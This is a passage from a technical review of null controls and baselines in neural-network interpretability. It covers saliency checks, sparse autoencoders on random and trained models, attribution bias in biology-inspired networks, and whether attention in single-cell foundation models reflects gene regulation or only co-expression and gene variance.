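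A method can also fail this check because of the images used to test it. If a picture contains a single object, a good explanation and a meaningless one may both highlight it. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures that contained several objects, only one of which determined the label, and found that guided backpropagation passed the check on these pictures.

Other explanation methods have the same weakness. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) lists probes, sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and even causal analyses among the methods that can produce plausible explanations of random networks. Its title refers to a study in which standard brain-scan analyses found regions of a dead salmon's brain that were predictive of social emotions.

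### Sparse autoencoders on random models

The most detailed test of SAEs is in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, which Heap, Lawson and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. They compared trained Pythia language models, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with three random versions of each. The first was the model before training. For the other two, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance. One of these kept the trained embeddings, which are the vectors that represent each token (a word or part of a word), and the other had random embeddings too. As a negative control, they fed the trained model fresh noise in place of every token's vector, so the same word had a different vector each time it appeared.

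They trained SAEs on each version and sampled 100 features from each SAE. They gave a large language model the passages where a feature was most active, and it wrote a description of the feature. They then gave it passages with some tokens marked, and it had to predict, from the description alone, whether the marked tokens were the ones that activated the feature. A good description gives a high AUROC on this task.

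For the largest model tested, the trained and random versions scored about the same, while the noise control scored near chance. For the smallest models, the random versions scored relatively low, so the trained versions were easier to tell apart from them.

Heap and colleagues suggest that the random models pass on structure that is already in the input. Suppose an input is a mixture of a few ingredients out of many, $\mathbf{x} = \mathbf{D}\mathbf{z}$, where $\mathbf{z}$ is mostly zeros and the columns of $\mathbf{D}$ are the ingredients' directions. Multiplying by a random weight matrix $\mathbf{W}$ gives

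$$\mathbf{W}\mathbf{x} = (\mathbf{W}\mathbf{D})\,\mathbf{z} .$$

The directions have changed, but the same few ingredients are active, so an SAE may still find them. Real networks also contain nonlinear steps, but in small experiments these didn't destroy the structure, and random networks sometimes seemed to make their input even sparser. Heap and colleagues leave open whether preserving the sparse structure or adding to it matters more in full-size models.

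The simplest ingredients of text are words. One feature from the untrained version of the 6.9-billion-parameter model was active on the word "papers", and it was just as active when the passage was about abrasive papers. Its automatic description mentions academic papers and court documents, which makes the feature sound as if it represents a concept.

To measure this, they calculated how widely each feature's activity spreads over different tokens. If $p_t$ is the share of the activity that falls on token $t$, the entropy is

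$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t .$$

A feature that responds to one word has an entropy of 0, while one that responds equally to eight words has an entropy of 3. Entropy rose in later layers of the trained models but stayed low in the random ones. Some features of the trained models responded to many different words and still had accurate descriptions. Training had produced more abstract features, but the average description score didn't reflect this.

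### Random autoencoders on a trained model

Korznikov and colleagues randomised parts of the SAE instead, leaving the language model fully trained, to test whether the scores depend on what the SAE learned. They made three baselines. The frozen decoder keeps each feature's direction fixed at a random value. The frozen encoder fixes the weights that determine which inputs activate each feature, also at random values. The soft-frozen decoder lets the directions change during training, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

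The table gives two of their scores for a middle layer of the language model Gemma-2-2B. The explained variance score is for the JumpReLU design, and the causal editing score is for BatchTopK. Causal editing tests whether swapping feature values can make the model output that Paris is in Japan while it still outputs that Parisians speak French.

| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Causal editing |
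|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72–0.74 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | about 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.58 | 0.57–0.62 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.60 | 0.63 |

The soft-frozen version also nearly tied on automatic descriptions, at 0.88 against 0.90. But this baseline is less random than it sounds. A direction $\mathbf{d}$ that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its random start $\mathbf{r}$ can be

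$$\mathbf{d} = 0.8\,\mathbf{r} + 0.6\,\mathbf{u},$$

where $\mathbf{u}$ is any unit vector at right angles to $\mathbf{r}$. Training can therefore still raise the similarity with a given target to about 0.6, far above the 0.02 that is typical of random directions in this model. The near-ties show that an SAE can score well with only partly learned directions, which is weaker than showing that random directions are enough.

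The completely frozen versions did clearly worse on both tests in the table. Their best result was on probing, which tests whether a single feature can identify a concept such as positive sentiment. With slightly denser features, the frozen decoder scored 0.70, the same as the trained SAE, and the frozen encoder scored 0.65. Korznikov and colleagues point out that with tens of thousands of features to choose from, some will fit a concept by chance. The same risk applies in biology, where researchers often search thousands of features for the best match to each database entry.

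### Protein models

Simon and Zou made a similar comparison with the small ESM-2 protein model, and the result strongly supported learning. They shuffled the values within each of the model's weight matrices and bias vectors, which keeps the numbers but destroys their arrangement. They then ran the same proteins through the shuffled model, trained new SAEs on its activity and repeated the comparison with Swiss-Prot. None of the new features matched a biological concept such as a binding site or a domain, while the real model had up to 2,548 matching features in a layer. They tried fewer training settings for the shuffled model (6 per layer instead of 20), but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

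Hundreds of features from the scrambled model matched single amino acids. This fits Heap and colleagues' explanation, because amino acids are the tokens of a protein model and random weights can pass on which one is present. A model has to combine several positions in a particular way to recognise a binding site. In the Pythia study, features that track one word could get full credit in the description scores, whereas most of the Swiss-Prot concepts need context. That may be why the Pythia comparison found a tie and the Swiss-Prot comparison found a clear difference.

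Simon and Zou's result is good evidence that training put the information there, but weaker evidence of what kind of information it is. Related proteins have similar sequences and often share annotations, so a feature could recognise a protein family without representing anything about how the family's binding site works. Simon and Zou mention evidence that protein language models mainly store sequence patterns that evolution has preserved. A review on PREreview, a platform for public reviews of preprints, praised the randomised comparison but noted that BLAST, a standard tool for finding similar sequences, could probably supply the missing annotations that the features suggested.

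Sequence similarity would therefore be a useful second baseline. Lu, Bau and Jin (2026) used a similar baseline for a model's answers in *RumiFold*. They trained Qwen3-8B, a general chat model, to predict protein structures and then to answer questions about proteins, using input from the protein language model ESM-C. On one set of questions, the resulting model, RumiFold, scored 66.2 for overlap with the reference wording, while copying the answer for the nearest protein in the training set scored 67.3. For proteins less than 30% identical to any training protein, RumiFold scored 45.9 and copying scored 42.5. This is the only sign in these results that the model had learned more than sequence similarity.

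Lu and colleagues also trained SAEs on the stored values that RumiFold uses when it answers a question. They labelled features with Swiss-Prot annotations, and 13.7% received a label, against 1.1% for an untrained SAE. RumiFold kept its trained weights in both cases, so the comparison shows that training the SAE finds features that fit the annotations much better than random ones do, but not that RumiFold's own training created them. The low figure for the untrained SAE is also partly a result of the labelling rule, because a feature only received a label if it beat an untrained SAE on held-out proteins.

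Comparing RumiFold with its ESM-C input, which its training didn't change, better shows what it learned. In ESM-C, 21.3% of SAE features received a label, so training on protein structure and function lowered the share. But most of the labelled features in ESM-C detected protein families. Of 69 active-site concepts, 7 had their own feature in ESM-C, 13 in RumiFold before its final training on protein function, and 19 after it.

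They also report a more direct test for attention. In a version of the model trained only to fold proteins, 39 attention heads (separate sets of attention weights) identified pairs of amino acids that are close together in the folded protein, with an AUROC above 0.85. When they switched off the weights added in training, no head scored above 0.67. Training clearly produced this match, which is unsurprising because the model was trained to predict the structure, and the structure determines which amino acids are close together.

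### Explanations that follow the wiring

Controls also matter for networks wired from known biology, because the wiring alone can make their explanations match it. Esser-Skala and Fortelny (2023), in *Reliable interpretability of biology-inspired deep neural networks*, examined this in P-NET, which predicts from the genetic changes in a prostate tumour whether the cancer has spread. Its hidden units stand for 9,229 genes and 3,073 pathways, with connections taken from pathway databases. Its developers trained it on data from 1,013 patients and ranked the units by their DeepLIFT scores to find genes and pathways relevant to the spread of cancer.

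Esser-Skala and Fortelny first retrained the network 50 times with different random starting weights. The predictions were about as accurate each time, but many of the scores changed. In two of the six layers, the unit that ranked first in the original network ranked second in the retrained ones. The scores varied more in DTox, another network of this type, where the correlation between the scores of two training runs ranged from 0.98 to −0.98. Esser-Skala and Fortelny recommend averaging the scores over many runs.

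Averaging over runs doesn't remove a bias that every run shares. To look for such a bias, they created control inputs in which every feature predicts the label perfectly. No gene is then more informative than any other, so consistent differences between units must come from the network's wiring. For example, a pathway that receives signals from 200 genes can collect far more relevance than one with 10. The scores differed clearly between units, and the differences were reproducible over 50 runs.

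They also trained P-NET on the real inputs with shuffled labels. Its predictions on new patients fell to chance, but the scores were again reproducible and had a correlation of 0.48 with the scores from real labels. A network that has learned nothing general about cancer can therefore give a stable ranking of cancer genes and pathways. P-NET already adjusted its scores for each unit's number of direct connections, but this didn't account for the information that units receive along indirect paths.

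Their correction measures how far each unit's score exceeds its score with shuffled labels. The androgen receptor gene, which has a well-established role in prostate cancer, kept a high score. TP53, one of the best-known cancer genes, got a negative one. The negative score means that the wiring alone was enough to produce a score as high as TP53's original one, not that TP53 is unimportant in prostate cancer.

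Esser-Skala and Fortelny support the correction by citing the literature on the androgen receptor, but this argument again relies on recovering known biology. Their test on four types of cancer is more convincing. Before the correction, the scores for different cancers correlated at 0.55 to 0.83, which suggests that much of each ranking depended little on the particular cancer. Afterwards, the correlations were −0.02 to 0.47. Such controls were rare when they reviewed the field: of 25 biology-inspired models, researchers had trained only one in replicates and compared only one with networks trained on shuffled labels.

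### Genes that match almost anything

TP53 is an example of how databases can bias a gene's score. It has many functions, and Esser-Skala and Fortelny note that it is known to bias computational analyses. Scientists have also studied some genes far more than others, and databases tend to record more links and functions for well-studied genes. In a network like P-NET, those extra links become connections, which can raise the gene's score.

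In other networks, the bias enters when researchers compare the explanation with a database. Suppose a gene has $k$ annotations, and each has an independent probability $q$ of looking relevant to the study. The probability that at least one of them does is

$$1 - (1-q)^k .$$

With $q = 0.05$, this probability is 10% for a gene with two annotations and 87% for a gene with forty, so a top-ranked gene with forty annotations will usually seem to make sense.

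The standard enrichment test doesn't correct for this, because it assumes that every gene was equally likely to make the list. In the earlier example, 400 of 20,000 genes served cell division, so a random list of 100 would contain two of them on average. Suppose that 2,000 of the genes are well studied, including 200 of the 400. If the explanation favours well-studied genes for some unrelated reason, a list of 100 will contain about ten cell-division genes. Under the test's assumption, the probability of getting that many by chance is less than one in ten thousand.

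One such reason could be gene activity. Very active genes are easier to detect, which may have made them easier to study, and integrated gradients tends to give them large scores even in an untrained network. Running the same analysis on an untrained network would reveal this. Researchers could also compare the list with random genes that have similar activity and similar numbers of annotations, much as the rewired networks in the simulation kept each gene's number of links.

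### Correlates pass too

A match that disappears when researchers scramble the model is good evidence that the model learned something from its data, but it may have learned a correlate rather than a cause. In the earlier example with two equally active genes, B caused the outcome and C did nothing, yet each got a weight of about 0.5. If someone shuffles the outcomes among the cells and fits the model again, neither gene predicts the outcome and both weights fall to about 0, so this control can't distinguish B from C.

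The earlier illustrative figures show how much this leaves open. In that example, a match appeared 95% of the time if the model had learned the mechanism and 80% of the time if it had learned only a correlate. Suppose also that untrained models produce the match 1% of the time, and that all three possibilities are equally likely at the start.

| Hypothesis | Before the match | After the match |
|---|---|---|
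| Learned nothing relevant | 33% | 0.6% |
| Learned a correlate | 33% | 45% |
| Learned the mechanism | 33% | 54% |

The first possibility is almost gone, but the odds of a mechanism over a correlate are only 1.19 to 1.

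## Single-cell models: regulation or co-expression?

A model trained on single cells may appear to have learned regulation when it has only learned a correlate of it, most likely co-expression. Researchers have examined this problem most closely in Geneformer and scGPT, starting with the attention weights.

### How attention became a gene network

The attention weights between the genes in a cell form a gene-by-gene table, which is also one way to represent a regulatory network. According to *scPRINT*, scGPT's network method averages the attention over cells and the heads of the last layer. It then converts the averages to ranks and compares normal cells with cells in which researchers have altered a gene.

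Checks on such networks can be limited. *Advancing bioinformatics with language models*, a review, shows the 20 genes most affected in an scGPT network after researchers repressed a transcription factor. It treats their overlap with known targets of the factor BHLHE40 as a sign of biological consistency. *PanFoMa* (2025) visually compares its attention network with scGPT's for genes associated with MHC class II molecules, and counts one additional relevant gene as an advantage. Most MHC class II genes encode proteins that display fragments of other proteins on the surface of immune cells. These genes don't regulate each other, but they are active together because the same regulator, CIITA, turns them on. A network that links them can therefore agree with known biology even if it contains no regulatory relationships.

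Training gives the models a reason to link such genes. Suppose a regulator with true activity $r$ switches on genes A and B equally, and a model has to fill in A. Let $r$ vary between cells with a variance of 1, and let B equal $r$ plus noise with a variance of 0.5. The RNA of transcription factors is often scarce, so let the measured activity of the regulator, $R$, equal $r$ plus noise with a variance of 2. If all activities are deviations from their averages, the best linear prediction of A is

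$$\hat{A} = \frac{R/2 + B/0.5}{1 + 1/2 + 1/0.5} \approx 0.14\,R + 0.57\,B .$$

The model should rely on B four times as much as on the regulator, even though B has no effect on A. If the model has to fill in the regulator instead, A and B both help, so its reliance on them doesn't show the direction of the influence either. *Genes Are Not Words* reports that models take this kind of shortcut, filling in hidden genes from closely correlated partners instead of learning the overall state of the cell.

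### Attention against a gene's variance

*Systematic evaluation of single-cell foundation model interpretability* (Kendiukhov, 2026) tested whether attention can predict which genes change activity when researchers silence another gene. The main data came from an earlier experiment that silenced 2,024 genes, one at a time, in more than 640,000 cells of the leukaemia cell line K562. For each silenced gene, Kendiukhov averaged Geneformer's attention between it and each of about 2,000 other genes across unaltered cells. The AUROC measured how well these scores picked out the genes whose activity changed. Kendiukhov chose layer 13 in advance because its attention had best matched known regulation in separate brain data.

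The attention scores had an AUROC of 0.704 over 280 silenced genes. The correlation between two genes' activities, which requires no neural network, scored 0.703. A gene's variance alone scored 0.881 on 151 of the silenced genes, and later tests on all 280 were consistent with this. Yet a ranking by variance is the same whichever gene is silenced, so it contains no information about links between genes. Variance probably does well because a change is easier to detect in a highly variable, highly active gene.

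A weak predictor can still be useful if it adds something new. To test this, Kendiukhov fitted models of the form

$$\log\frac{p_{gt}}{1-p_{gt}} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 m_t + \beta_2 v_t + \beta_3 d_t + \beta_4 a_{gt} ,$$

where $p_{gt}$ is the probability that gene $t$ changes when gene $g$ is silent. The gene-level features are the mean activity $m_t$, the variance $v_t$ and the dropout rate $d_t$, which is the share of cells with no detected RNA from the gene. Only the attention score $a_{gt}$ depends on which gene the experiment silenced. Without attention, the model had an AUROC of 0.895 on silenced genes that it had not seen. Adding attention changed this by −0.0004, and adding correlation instead changed it by −0.002. More flexible models and harder tests didn't produce a meaningful gain either.

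In RPE1, a cell line from the retina, attention seemed to do much better. It scored 0.748 over 1,251 silenced genes, against 0.658 for correlation. The analysis had included more genes than in K562, but using the K562 rule made the advantage larger. Kendiukhov then repeated the other controls:

| AUROC for genes that change | K562 | RPE1 |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.704 | 0.747 |
| Correlation | 0.703 | 0.658 |
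| Variance | 0.881 | 0.866 |
| All three gene-level features | 0.895 | 0.942 |
| Change from adding attention | −0.0004 | +0.0001 |
| Attention, among genes with similar gene-level features | 0.609 | 0.568 |

In RPE1, attention again added nothing to the gene-level features. Among genes with similar features, correlation scored 0.561, so attention's advantage almost disappeared. Attention had apparently done better because it more closely reflected how active and variable a gene is, not because it better identified what regulates the gene. In a K562 experiment that activated genes instead of silencing them, attention scored lower than correlation (0.55 against 0.65).

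### What this test could have detected

An obvious objection, familiar from the simulated gene network, is that a gene can respond without being a direct target, and a direct target may hardly respond. Suppose that silencing a gene changes 56 of 2,000 others, which is about the average rate in the K562 data, and that six of the 56 are direct targets. A perfect map of direct regulation would rank those six first and the rest in random order, so its AUROC would be

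$$\frac{6}{56}\times 1 + \frac{50}{56}\times 0.5 \approx 0.55 .$$

This is far below the score for variance, so the fact that variance beats attention says little about whether attention reflects regulation.

The test of added value is fairer. If the six targets are typical of the genes that change, adding the perfect map would move them to the top of the ranking and raise the AUROC by about $\frac{6}{56}(1-0.895) \approx 0.011$. Kendiukhov's 95% confidence interval for the contribution of attention runs from −0.001 to 0. This is good evidence that attention does not contain an accurate map, but the test could miss a weak or incomplete one.

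Kendiukhov also ran the procedure on simulated cells with planted links, where adding pairwise scores raised the AUROC by between 0.45 and 0.52. The simulation rescaled each gene's activity so that variance carried no information. Gene-level features would then score about 0.5, and a gain that large means the planted links were easy to find. The simulation shows that the procedure works, but not that it would detect a weak signal alongside strong gene-level features.

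### Removing the "regulatory" heads

Kendiukhov ranked Geneformer's 324 attention heads by how well they matched TRRUST, a database of transcription factors and their experimentally supported targets. Switching off the 50 best-matching heads changed the AUROC for silenced genes from 0.704 to 0.701, which was not a significant difference. Switching off 20 random heads lowered it to 0.697, a small but significant drop. Kendiukhov concluded that the heads that look regulatory matter less than random ones.

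There may be a simpler explanation. This test measures how well the attention scores predict the experiment, not how well Geneformer does, and 0.704 is the score for layer 13. If Kendiukhov read the scores from that layer throughout, removing heads in later layers could not affect them. This would explain why removing every head in layer 14 left the AUROC exactly unchanged. The match with TRRUST is strongest in late layers, so many of the top heads may come too late to affect the measurement, whereas random heads come from the whole network. Removing the top heads did change Geneformer's final output, 23 times as much as removing random heads did.

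After removing attention heads from scGPT, Kendiukhov instead measured how well the remaining attention matched the known regulation in TRRUST. Removing the 20 best heads lowered that AUROC by 0.04 to 0.10, depending on the tissue, about as much as removing 20 random heads. Known regulation is therefore probably not concentrated in a few heads, but this test doesn't show what scGPT uses for its predictions. Attention is poorly suited to showing that because, as Rezaei Jafari and colleagues point out, it doesn't depend on which output one wants to explain.

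### A narrower conclusion

*BMC Genomics* published Kendiukhov's evaluation in July 2026. The February preprint made a broader claim in its title, *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, and listed the lack of a decisive positive control as a limitation. The journal version adds the simulation and limits its negative conclusion to predicting which genes respond to a perturbation. It also says that attention recovers some known regulation.

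The evidence for that recovery is mixed. At layer 13, attention ranked known targets above other genes for all nine transcription factors that had enough targets to test, with an average AUROC of 0.654. In RPE1 cells, the average over 54 factors was only 0.559. The preprint also lists a score of 0.63 for K562 attention on randomised networks that keep each gene's number of links, close to its 0.66 on the real links.

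Two of the controls suggest that the problem lies more in the activity of individual genes than in co-expression. Correcting for how strongly each pair of genes is co-expressed left 97% of the late-layer match with TRRUST intact. But in K562 cells, correcting for the activity statistics of the individual genes removed about 76% of the above-chance match. Attention may therefore match TRRUST mainly because it gives certain genes more weight, and only partly because it links the right pairs.

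To recover more links, Kendiukhov proposes grouping cells by their state and scoring the links within each group. This improved one measure of the match with TRRUST by up to 1.85 times. As described, the method uses the model to help group cells but scores the links by ordinary correlation, so the improvement is not evidence that attention encodes regulation.

The models' internal activity gives a more favourable result. *Residual-stream geometry of single-cell foundation models carries incremental gene-regulatory signal across tissues* added this activity to standard methods that infer networks from gene expression, which raised the AUROC for regulatory links by 0.023 to 0.085, depending on the tissue or dataset. The gain applies to new links between genes that the method has already seen, not to unseen genes. It might therefore partly reflect which genes have many links, and a comparison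 with rewired networks would help to rule this out.

### What sparse autoencoders found

In *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, Kendiukhov (2026) trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on every layer of Geneformer and scGPT, which produced 82,525 active features for Geneformer and 24,527 for scGPT. Kendiukhov took the 20 genes that activated each feature most and tested them for enrichment in five databases. Depending on the layer, 45–59% of Geneformer's features and 29–34% of scGPT's matched at least one entry. For example, one feature was most active on CDK1, CDC20, DLGAP5 and PBK, which are all involved in cell division.

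The atlas doesn't compare these rates with an untrained model's, so it's unclear how much of the match comes from training. Even with random weights, Geneformer would preserve some information about each gene's place in its ranked input list. An SAE could therefore find a feature for the top of the list, where genes for ribosomes are common, and an enrichment test would label it "translation". The match rate was in fact highest in the first layer Kendiukhov examined.

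To test whether Geneformer uses the features, Kendiukhov set 50 well-annotated features in layer 11 to zero, one at a time, and measured

$$\text{specificity} = \frac{\left|\text{mean change in output for the annotated genes}\right|}{\left|\text{mean change in output for all other genes}\right|} .$$

The median specificity was 2.36, and 30 of the 50 features scored above 2. This is reasonable evidence that the features affect the expected predictions, but the ratio may overstate their selectivity. Increases and decreases among the other genes can cancel out, which makes the denominator small. Removing the feature with the highest specificity, 114.5, changed the predictions for other genes by only 0.002 on average. Some specificity is also expected because Kendiukhov named each feature after the genes that activate it most, and removing a feature mainly affects places where it was active.

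We can learn little about scGPT from the same experiment, because Kendiukhov had not saved the original activity values and gave every gene a placeholder value of 1. All genes were therefore equally active in the model's input. The median was 0.98, which would otherwise mean no specificity.

In the last test, Kendiukhov checked whether Geneformer's features reflect regulation by running cells with a silenced gene through the model and seeing which features changed. At least one feature changed for 92 of the 100 silenced genes. But the changed features contained more of a transcription factor's known targets than expected by chance for only 3 of the 48 transcription factors among them.

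### How all three results can be true

Suppose each feature stands for a group of 20 genes that are active together. Many groups will match a pathway, because genes in the same pathway are often co-expressed. Removing a feature will disrupt the predictions for its group, because the model uses the activity of some members to predict the others. Both results can occur even if the model hasn't learned what controls the group.

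Now suppose that a transcription factor has ten known targets among 2,000 genes, and that each target belongs to a different group. Silencing the factor may change several of these groups, but the test would not count any of them as specific to the factor, because a random list of 20 genes would contain at least one of the ten targets about 10% of the time. The model would have features for the pathways but none for the factor's set of targets.

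This fits the atlas well, but the low count has other possible causes. TRRUST contains only a fraction of real regulatory links, as Kendiukhov acknowledges. The test used just 20 cells per silenced gene, and an average of 2.54 features responded, so the search for known targets usually covered about 50 top genes. More importantly, the known targets may not have changed much in the cells themselves, in which case even a model that had learned regulation perfectly would fail. Running the same enrichment test directly on the measured gene activity would show how many of the 48 factors could have passed.

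Kendiukhov checked whether the SAEs were at fault by training new ones on cells from several tissues as well as K562. The number of factors that passed rose from 3 to 5, but none of the original three passed again. If each factor had a 5% chance of passing by accident, two or three of the 48 would pass, so these may well be chance results. Kendiukhov concludes that the limitation lies in Geneformer. But the new SAEs were tested with the same silenced cells and the same database, so this control can't rule out either as the cause.

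### Tracing features through the network

A follow-up, *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (Kendiukhov, 2026), removed features one at a time and recorded which features in later layers changed. In Geneformer, this gave 52,116 connections from 120 starting features. When both features in a connection had annotations, they shared at least one database term 53% of the time. Some connections look like textbook biology, such as one from DNA repair to the machinery that separates chromosomes.

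The 53% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often random pairs of features share a term. Kendiukhov chose starting features that were especially well annotated, and some connected pairs shared more than 140 terms. With the multi-tissue SAEs, the figure rose to about 69%, and it was almost the same for K562 cells as for cells from other tissues. How biological the connections look therefore depends heavily on which SAE researchers use.

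The connections predicted real experiments poorly. Kendiukhov converted them into predictions about individual genes and compared these with the K562 silencing data. The predicted direction of change was right 56.4% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and the correlation between the predicted and measured sizes of the change was 0.038. Of 599 silenced genes, 36 had significantly more responding genes among their predicted targets than expected. At Kendiukhov's 5% threshold, about 30 would do so by chance.

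The attention evaluation, the atlas and the circuit study reach similar conclusions, but they are less independent than they seem because they have the same author, rely on the same silencing experiment and use TRRUST.

### Marker genes are an easier case

A marker gene only has to accompany a cell type, not cause it, so a model that has learned only correlations can still have learned everything in a list of markers. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues, who also ran the simulated gene network described earlier, tested this kind of recovery in scGPT and in Cell2Sentence, a family of language models that read a cell as a list of gene names, with the most active first.

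The group left each model unchanged and trained a linear classifier on its internal activity to recognise cell types. The data were about 61,000 blood cells of 22 subtypes and a similar number of brain cell nuclei. The group used layer-wise relevance propagation to score each gene's contribution to the classifier's answer, and average precision to measure how close to the top the known markers ranked. If a cell has two markers and they rank first and fourth, the precision is 1 at the first marker and 2/4 at the second, so the average is 0.75.

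In both families of models, the attributions found markers far better than a ranking by gene activity. For blood subtypes, they also matched the markers better when the classifier was right than when it was wrong. The group checked faithfulness by masking genes in order of their attribution scores. Relevance propagation did best in every model tested, while in scGPT integrated gradients did worse than a random order.

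Gene rank remains a confounder. Relevance was highest for the most active genes and fell steadily down the list, especially in the largest Cell2Sentence model. Those genes may be informative, or the model may just give more weight to the start of its input. Position can't fully explain why the attributions recovered markers, because they did so clearly better than a ranking by activity. But it could still inflate the scores of individual genes, and the experiment can't separate that effect from how informative the genes are.

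The choice of markers also makes a match more likely. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues collected candidate markers from databases, then assessed how specific each was to a cell type in the same data they used for the test. Any accurate classifier would probably rely on such genes, so a simple classifier trained directly on gene activity would be a useful baseline for showing what the foundation models add.

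They also examined markers that two similar subtypes share. For example, CCL5 and GZMA are markers of both CD4 and CD8 effector memory T cells, two closely related kinds of immune cell. Shared markers contributed almost nothing to telling the subtypes apart on their own, but they often favoured one subtype when their interactions with other genes were included. In Cell2Sentence, CCL5 and GZMA favoured the CD8 cells, whose gene lists contained them much more often.

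## Removing a matched feature from the model

Researchers can test whether a model uses a labelled feature by removing the feature and checking which predictions get worse, as Kendiukhov did in Geneformer. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes a version of this experiment with more controls. That version used the Pythia language models, so its concepts are words, but the same steps would work for a biological model.

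### The experiment step by step

The team trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on two layers in each of two Pythia models. They split the text into three parts and used the first to train the SAEs.

They used the second part to label each feature with the next token most enriched where the feature was active. If a token comes next at 1% of all positions but at 20% of the positions where a feature is active, its enrichment is 20. A label passed the test if its enrichment was above 4.

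They used the third part to test the labels, so a coincidence in the labelling data couldn't also count as support. If $\mathbf{x}$ is the model's activity at some position, $f$ is how active the feature is there and $\mathbf{d}$ is its direction, removing the feature gives

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} - f\,\mathbf{d} .$$

The rest of the activity stays as it was. The team then measured the change in the model's loss, which is $-\ln p$ when the model gives the correct next token a probability of $p$. Let $\Delta L_C$ be the average rise in loss at positions where the correct token is the feature's label, and $\Delta L_{\neg C}$ the average rise everywhere else. The specificity score is

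$$S = \frac{\Delta L_C - \Delta L_{\neg C}}{\mathrm{SE}\left[\Delta L_C - \Delta L_{\neg C}\right]} ,$$

where SE is the standard error. Suppose that removing a feature lowers the probability of its label from 0.50 to 0.37, which raises the loss by 0.30, and that the loss elsewhere rises by 0.02. With a standard error of 0.08, $S = 0.28/0.08 = 3.5$.

The label had support if $S$ was above 1.96 and $\Delta L_C$ was positive. If removing a feature hurt all predictions equally, $S$ would exceed 1.96 about 2.5% of the time. Requiring a positive $\Delta L_C$ excludes features whose removal only improves the other predictions.

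### Enriched features and their controls

The team first checked that the enrichment test could reject meaningless features. For each SAE they made four such features: a random direction, a learned direction with its coordinates shuffled, a learned direction with added noise, and a feature that was almost never active. The test rejected all 16. But these were easy cases, because none scored above 1.2, while the learned features used to make the noisy versions scored 137 to 187.

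They then took the 150 most enriched features from each SAE, 600 in total. Of these, 191 had labels too rare in the third part of the text to test. For 118 of those, the label was the "send" in "Townsend", which came from a single article. Another four had no suitable control, which left 405. The controls were features from the same layer that were about as active but had different labels, and the team tested them on the original feature's label.

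Ablation supported 183 of the 405 enriched features (45%), compared with 0.5% for the matched controls. The control figure is low partly because each feature had three controls and most of them had to pass. With one control per feature, it was 2%, about what chance predicts. Enrichment is evidence that a feature has a specific function in the model, but more than half of the strongly enriched features failed the test.

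The model may not use those features specifically to predict their labels, or the test may have missed that use. To measure how much the test misses, the team also removed the directions in which a small change most increases the model's score for the label, which should matter by construction.

| Model and layer | Enriched features supported | Matched controls supported | Constructed directions detected |
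|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, layer 4 | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.79 |
| Pythia-160M, layer 8 | 0.54 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Pythia-410M, layer 8 | 0.42 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Pythia-410M, layer 16 | 0.58 | 0.00 | 0.55 |

In the larger model, removing these directions often hurt predictions of the label less than other predictions, so these removals don't show how sensitive the test was. In the smaller model, the test detected 90% of the directions but supported only 40% of the enriched features. A 10% miss rate can't explain that gap, although the test may miss weaker effects more often.

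The team also tried the reverse, adding a feature where it was normally inactive and checking whether the model predicted the label better. This test supported 65% of the features, including 100 of the 222 that had failed the ablation test. Another 30% failed both tests. The 65% is hard to compare with the 45% from the ablation test because the team ran no matched controls for adding features.

They changed several parts of the analysis after seeing the first results, including the definition of a label and the standard error. The first version gave similar figures (0.46 against 0.07), so the changes probably don't explain the finding.

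In a biological version, researchers would also have to decide which prediction should get worse when they remove the feature. This is clear when the label is itself a token, but not when it is "zinc-binding site". For a protein model, they could compare the loss on hidden amino acids inside annotated sites with the loss outside them, but they would miss a feature that detects the site but helps the model to predict the amino acids around it.

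### A similarity score that ignores the claim

The same paper includes a separate experiment on the protein model ESM-2, which didn't involve SAE features. The team fitted a linear map from the activity of a small ESM-2 model to that of a larger one, then asked which tests could tell a correct map from a meaningless one. A common similarity score for two networks is linear CKA,

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F} ,$$

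where $X$ and $Y$ are the centred activities of the two models on the same inputs and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The map doesn't appear in this formula, so rotating it at random leaves the score unchanged.

The team accepted a map if either CKA or $R^2$, the share of variance that the map explained on held-out proteins, was above 0.5. This rule accepted 12 of 15 null maps, all because of CKA. Using $R^2$ alone would have rejected every null map, but also at least half of the genuine maps, whose median $R^2$ was 0.47.

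Interventions worked much better. The team changed the small model's activity at one position, used the map to make the corresponding change in the larger model, and compared how the two models' predictions of hidden amino acids changed. The median correlation was about 1.00 for the genuine maps and at most 0.03 for the nulls, so the test rejected all 15 nulls. A high CKA is therefore no evidence for a particular map. The intervention shows only that the two models correspond to each other, not that either corresponds to a protein.

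### Features that match but never fire

Researchers can also label SAE features by estimating the direction in the model's activity that represents a concept, then finding the feature whose direction is closest. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) tested this method on a small artificial network that compresses 32 known concepts into 8 dimensions and represents 22 of them well. A feature counted as a match if its absolute cosine similarity to the concept's true direction was at least 0.90.

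A well-trained SAE had matches for all 22 concepts. Two of the matched features never fired in 500 samples that contained the concept, although their similarities were 0.9997 and 0.9998. In a deliberately poor SAE, 3 of 18 matches never fired. Bal's abstract reports up to 77%, but that figure comes from an earlier run in which 17 of 22 nearest features never fired, and most of those 17 were below the 0.90 threshold.

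The near-perfect failures occur because the network stored some pairs of concepts in opposite directions, $\mathbf{d}$ and $-\mathbf{d}$, and the SAE learned only one feature for each pair. The feature is active when the activity points along $\mathbf{d}$, but the SAE sets negative values to zero, so the feature is inactive for the other concept. It still matches both concepts because the similarity ignores the sign.

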